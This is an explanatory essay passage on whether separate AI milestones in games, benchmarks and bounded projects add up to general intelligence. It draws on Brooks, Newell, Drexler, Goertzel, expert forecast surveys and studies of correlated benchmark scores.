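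ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Paktechstan, it will test whether AI can create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

### Commercial games

In early 2026 Julian Togelius, Georgios Yannakakis and Sam Earle said that no AI system could learn to play arbitrary commercial games at human speed. Doing so would be harder than ARC-AGI-3, because a system would have to cope with detailed graphics, real-time action and stories that may take dozens of hours to finish.

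*AI GameStore* (2026) tested seven leading models in short sessions on simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam. Language models were used to build these versions, and people checked the work. On most of the games, even the best models scored less than 10% of the human average, and they had particular trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaved.

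Later models have made part of this out of date. By July, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and had beaten the card game Slay the Spire. It had also won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended. The *AI GameStore* scores date from when every leading model still scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, so they are a poor guide to what models could do by the end of the year.

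The claim about arbitrary games still stands, though. OpenAI chose which successes to mention. The internet is full of advice on Pokémon FireRed, and Slay the Spire 2 is a sequel to a game the model could have read about. All these games also wait for the player to decide, at least when it matters, so they don't test whether a model can learn to react in time. GPT-6 Astra matched people in the number of actions it needed, but only in games that most people finish or abandon within half an hour. To refute Togelius and his colleagues, someone would have to pick many commercial games without knowing which suit the model, then compare its progress with that of new human players hour by hour.

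### Games whose rules change

In *Games of Knightian Uncertainty* (2024), Samothrakis, Soemers and Machlanski argued that success at Go, chess, poker and Atari had not led to general intelligence, and that games would be relevant to it again only if agents had to adapt when the rules changed without warning. The agents would have no earlier data on the new rules and no simulator to practise in. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risks to which people can attach probabilities from uncertainty where they can't. A poker player can calculate the chances of the next card, but a player whose opponent's pieces suddenly start moving differently has no basis for estimating probabilities.

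ARC-AGI-3 partly does this. The rules are unknown at the start, and later levels introduce new objects and constraints, so a player has to keep revising what it has learned. *VISTA* (2026), which describes a harness for the test, notes that an agent needs to carry knowledge between levels while continuing to adapt. But the levels of a game share their underlying mechanics, so what the player learned in the first is usually still true in the last. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that a model would notice if something it relied on stopped being true. The test that Samothrakis and colleagues want would change the rules halfway through a level and count the actions the model wasted before changing its plan.

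### DeepMind and EVE Online

In November 2025 DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, an agent built on the general model Gemini that plays three-dimensional games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse. It can follow a person's instructions in games it didn't train on, and it improves by practising tasks that Gemini sets and scores. DeepMind acknowledged that the agent still had difficulty with long, many-step tasks.

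EVE Online, the subject of a DeepMind project in 2026, consists mostly of long tasks. Thousands of people share one simulated galaxy in the game, which was released in 2003. They mine, build ships, trade in markets whose prices depend on other players, and form alliances that can fight wars lasting months. The software fixes what a ship can do, but other players determine much of what happens next, so a plan that worked last month may fail because an ally has changed sides.

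EVE Online is therefore far less bounded than Go or ARC-AGI-3. It also has no win condition. One player may want to get rich, while another spends a year gaining a rival alliance's trust to rob it, and the game doesn't rank one above the other. Researchers can count money or ships, but an agent trained to maximise either might neglect the alliances that a good player depends on.

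## Whether separate successes add up to general intelligence

A good EVE Online player has to fight, trade and keep allies all at once, so a program that had mastered each skill separately might still play badly. Supporters of bounded projects face the same difficulty on a larger scale. They rarely spell out why a series of separate successes should lead to AGI, but the argument needs four premises:

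1. Researchers can improve different abilities separately.
2. They can combine the improvements in one general system.
3. Partial success shows up as measurable progress.
4. The milestones already reached indicate how much distance is left.

If researchers can improve abilities separately and then combine them, the strategy could eventually produce AGI. The claims about progress and distance matter because without them nobody could tell whether the strategy was working.

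### Brooks on dividing up intelligence

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought AI researchers had divided intelligence in the wrong places. In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, quoted in a historical review of the same name, he complained of a "retreat into specialized subproblems". Some researchers believed the pieces would all fit together one day. Brooks replied that nobody yet understood human-level intelligence well enough to know what the right pieces were.

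One of his examples was a chair. A programmer might give a planning program the facts that a person can sit on a chair and can stand on it, and the program could then work out how to reach a banana hanging from the ceiling. But a real chair also has a size, a colour and perhaps a cushion. Most of the problem is recognizing that only those two facts matter, and the programmer has already done that. A vision group and a planning group could each succeed for years and then find that real cameras don't produce the list of facts the planner needs.

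In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks proposed building complete but very simple creatures and adding to them. One of his early robots worked in layers:

1. The bottom layer moved the robot away from anything that came too close.
2. When that worked, his team added a layer that picked a new random direction every few seconds. The bottom layer still prevented collisions.
3. A further layer looked for a distant place and steered towards it, correcting for any detours.

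Each layer connected sensors directly to motors, and a higher layer could override the ones below. The robot had no central model of the room. After each addition, the team tested the whole robot in a real building, where they would soon notice if a part worked only in theory. Brooks also argued that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and sense their surroundings, but much less time to go on to produce language and expert knowledge. He inferred that the later abilities must be fairly simple once the earlier ones exist.

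Brooks's criticism fits the blocks world very well, since Winograd had given SHRDLU exactly the kind of tidy description that Brooks distrusted. His alternative has done less well, and in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* he conceded that nothing built so far came close to the field's larger hopes. Oren Etzioni argued in *Intelligence without Robots* that researchers could study complete agents in real software environments, such as operating systems and databases, where experiments are cheaper and there are no robots to repair. The broadest AI systems today work mainly with text and software. They could write essays and prove theorems before robots could reliably do housework, the reverse of the order Brooks expected.

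That doesn't show that a mind can be built from separately developed abilities. Language models learned many abilities at once, so nobody had to decide where one ended and the next began. Developers do now improve particular skills separately, for example by training a model further in mathematics, and this works at least to some extent. But the clearest successes have come from adding to a system that already had broad abilities.

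### Newell and Drexler on combining the parts

Allen Newell, who had once hoped that chess would reveal the core of human thought, questioned whether separate findings in psychology would add up. His 1973 paper, *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, commented on a symposium whose experiments he greatly admired. According to Mind Hacks' *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (2015), he complained that psychologists studied one phenomenon at a time, such as how people rotate shapes in their minds, and used it to settle an either-or question, such as whether the mind works on things one after another or in parallel. Newell couldn't see how the answers would ever combine into an understanding of the mind.

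Part of the problem was that people can do the same task in different ways. One person might remember the digits 1-9-4-5 by repeating them, and another as the year World War II ended. If two experimenters don't know which method their subjects used, they can't safely combine their results, however careful each experiment was.

As remedies, Newell suggested that psychologists build complete models of how people do a task, study every aspect of one complex task such as chess, or write a single program that could do many tasks, such as all the parts of an intelligence test. He thought a complex enough task would force researchers to bring many abilities together, but Deep Blue later won at chess using very few of them. A bounded project leads researchers to combine abilities only if there is no easier way to do the task.

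The analogy with AI is imperfect, because Newell wanted to explain the mind, whereas engineers can join two programs and see whether the result works. Eric Drexler, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that such combinations could go all the way. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each do a bounded job but together can do anything a general system could. His slides for a workshop that year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, give the core of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

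1. AI systems come from research and development.
2. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, and AI can automate tasks.
3. Automating them speeds up the creation of new AI services, including services that create other services.
4. So the collection can eventually cover any task, because it can develop a service for whatever is missing.

For example, if a hospital wanted a better way to schedule its nurses, one service might gather the records, another train a scheduling program and a third test it. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler said that "comprehensive" takes the place of "general" in this picture, and that agents are useful products of the technology rather than its centre.

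This is the best available defence of the claim that bounded successes can add up to general intelligence. Its weak point is the service that develops other services. That service has to understand what the hospital wants, notice that a cheap schedule would exhaust the nurses, and decide which programs to build. If it can do that for every request, it already has much of the breadth that many separate services were supposed to provide together. Drexler would hardly deny this, since he calls automated service development general intelligence in his slides. The disagreement is then about whether the generality lies mainly in that one service or is spread across many.

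Events since 2019 support half of his account. AI systems now write much of the software that developers need, and they use specialised tools, but those narrow tools usually work together because a large general model chooses and directs them. Narrow research can also help when its methods transfer to other work, even if the finished systems don't fit together. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson points out that many goals AGI enthusiasts dismissed as too limited, including game playing, later helped to advance machine intelligence.

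### Goertzel on parts that fail until they work together

A research programme that combines parts might show little sign of progress until late. Ben Goertzel, who had doubted that success at Atari would carry over to richer settings, also doubted that tests could track a general system while it was incomplete. In a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) judged that final success, such as a robot graduating from university, was fairly easy to measure compared with partial progress.

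In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) proposed an explanation they called "tricky cognitive synergy". On this view, a mind has separate mechanisms for different kinds of memory, such as facts, skills and past experiences. Each mechanism runs into its own combinatorial explosion, which the others help limit. For example, someone fixing a leaking tap could consider thousands of plans, but the memory of an earlier repair might cut them to two. Without that memory, the planning mechanism might never finish. A system missing one of its ten parts could therefore perform very poorly, and a narrow program written for the test could easily beat it. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) tries to make the idea of cognitive synergy mathematically precise.

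Goertzel's claim is hard to test because, if it is true, a nearly finished system can score as low as a hopeless one. A team could blame years of bad results on a part it had yet to add. To make its design testable, the team would have to name the missing part in advance and predict which scores would rise sharply once it was added. If those scores barely moved, that would count against the design. Researchers could also start with a system that is already general and remove one part at a time. The claim implies that performance would collapse across many tasks, so a gradual decline would refute it for that type of system.

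In bounded projects, the closest match to such an experiment showed a gradual decline. When DeepMind removed any one of AlphaGo's main parts, the program grew weaker but still had a higher rating than the best rival program. Goertzel could fairly object that AlphaGo doesn't count because it was not a general system. Language models are harder for him to dismiss. Their scores rose over several generations, long before they matched people on most of the tests, so at least one route to broad ability has produced visible progress along the way.

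A milder version of his claim holds up. On ARC-AGI-3, some models' scores rose sharply when the software around them let them keep their earlier reasoning, so a capable system can score low because it lacks one component. Developers have good reason to try adding that component before they give up on the system, but if it doesn't help, they have much less reason to keep assuming that success is close.

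### How the experts' dates fared

Bar-Hillel attacked the claim that milestones indicate the remaining distance, calling it the fallacy of the first step. Forecasts can help test this claim. If researchers knew roughly where each milestone lay on the way to AGI, they should have been able to predict their order.

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues reported a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers. For each milestone, the respondents estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of reaching it. Some of the results have since come due, or arrived early:

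| Milestone | 50% date in the 2016 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Robots missed the date |
| Translate about as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | Roughly on time or early |
| Write a high-school essay that would get a good grade | 2026 | Language models could do this by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | About 2050 | Specialised provers solved every problem from the 2025 contest |

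About half of events should come before their 50% dates and half after, so a single early or late event doesn't make a forecast wrong. The researchers' mistake about the order is more revealing. They expected machines to do laundry almost three decades before mastering the Putnam, but machines mastered the Putnam within ten years and missed the forecast date for laundry. Reaching one milestone was therefore a poor guide to how close the others were, even for people who built these systems.

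Forecasts for general AI show a similar pattern. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The date by which they gave this a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in a similar 2022 survey, although AI systems had beaten professionals at poker, StarCraft II and Dota 2 in between. It then dropped to 2047 in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and conducted within a year of ChatGPT's release. The surveys can't prove what changed people's minds, but respondents seem to have learned much more about the distance to AGI from one broad system than from several narrow successes.

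We shouldn't rely too heavily on any of these dates. Respondents asked about automating every occupation instead of every task gave dates about 75 years later in the 2016 survey and 69 years later in the 2023 survey. An occupation is largely a set of tasks, so a gap that wide suggests that many respondents had no settled idea of how far away general AI was.

### Why scores on different tests rise together

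Evidence from current models gives the distance claim more support, at least for systems that are already broad. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, and psychologists call the single number that best summarises this pattern the "general factor". Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in AI and found an average correlation of 0.73 across 591 models and 12 tests, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 even between tests from different categories, compared with 0.79 within a category.

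The size of a general factor follows from the correlations. If every pair among *K* tests has the same correlation *r*, one factor accounts for this share of the variation in scores:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

With 12 unrelated tests, *r* is 0 and the share is 1/12, or 8%. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.79 among 12 tests on a public leaderboard. The formula gives a share of 81% for that correlation, and the measured share was 79%. In people, the share is typically 40% to 60%, according to Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026).

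A large general factor doesn't prove that one underlying ability exists. Suppose a developer improves a model's chess and its Spanish through separate work, and both scores rise by ten points a year. Across ten years of models, the two scores will correlate perfectly, even though neither skill helped the other. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* calls this the "contingent" explanation for the correlation. On the "deep" explanation, one ability determines scores on tasks that look unrelated, and developers can only raise those scores together.

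Several studies have tried to separate the two by removing the effect of general progress:

- Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in one large set of results appeared to be a stand-in for model size. Zhu reports that adjusting for size lowered the average correlation in that work from 0.64 to 0.48.
- Zhu adjusted for release date, which lowered the main factor's share of the variation that tests have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample was small enough that the true drop could be zero or more than twice as large.
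- Krakauer compared models from the same period. One factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64% after reasoning models arrived. The later figure comes from only four models, so it is little more than a hint.

Adjusting for size and date is imperfect, because bigger and newer models may really have more general ability. Still, a good deal of correlation remains after the adjustments, and it is useful for prediction. Zhu found that a model's average score on the other 11 tests predicted 77% of the variation in its scores on tests of professional and agent work.

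Smaller, more specific patterns also remain. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) needed three factors to describe 29 models, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) found that scores on creativity tests share a factor that persists after controlling for reasoning ability. Epoch AI found a weak second pattern that distinguished Anthropic's Claude models, which were unusually good at acting as agents but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI took this as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on agents and coding. The weakness in mathematics didn't last, and Claude later helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Either explanation can account for this improvement, since Anthropic may have raised a general ability or put more work into mathematics.

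If the deep explanation is right, researchers can't improve abilities separately in the way the strategy assumes, but any hard test becomes a fair measure of general progress. If the contingent one is right, they can work on one ability at a time, but each milestone is little evidence of progress in other abilities, and every further skill has to be developed separately. Current models probably fall somewhere between the two. In either case, the correlations come from language models, which all started out broad. If the studies had included AlphaGo, it would have had the top score at Go and scored zero on every other test.

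### Uneven abilities

Correlations also can't show whether all models share the same weakness. They compare models with each other, so the ranking can stay perfectly consistent even if every model is bad at reading pictures. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests for such weaknesses with 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the test-taker sees a group of coffee mugs and has to count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

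The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with errors at random, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time. The test also exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one model in a trial group had got it wrong. But the errors were far from random, since 73% of them involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

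A system can contribute to a famous proof and still miscount mugs. People who succeed at something very hard can usually do the easy things too, which is why a milestone is so persuasive. That inference is much weaker for AI, even when the system is general.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that a more important kind of unevenness is the "growing chasm" between tasks where success is easy to verify, on which AI has progressed rapidly, and open-ended tasks. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. These results are early, and reviewers also reject many human papers, so the rejections show that the work fell short but not by how much. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which could narrow the gap quickly.

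If they are right, anyone who estimates the remaining distance to AGI from a list of milestones will tend to think it is closer than it is. The organisers of a bounded project have to choose a task whose results somebody can check, and reinforcement learning also works best on such tasks. The milestones therefore come almost entirely from the kinds of task where AI is strongest.
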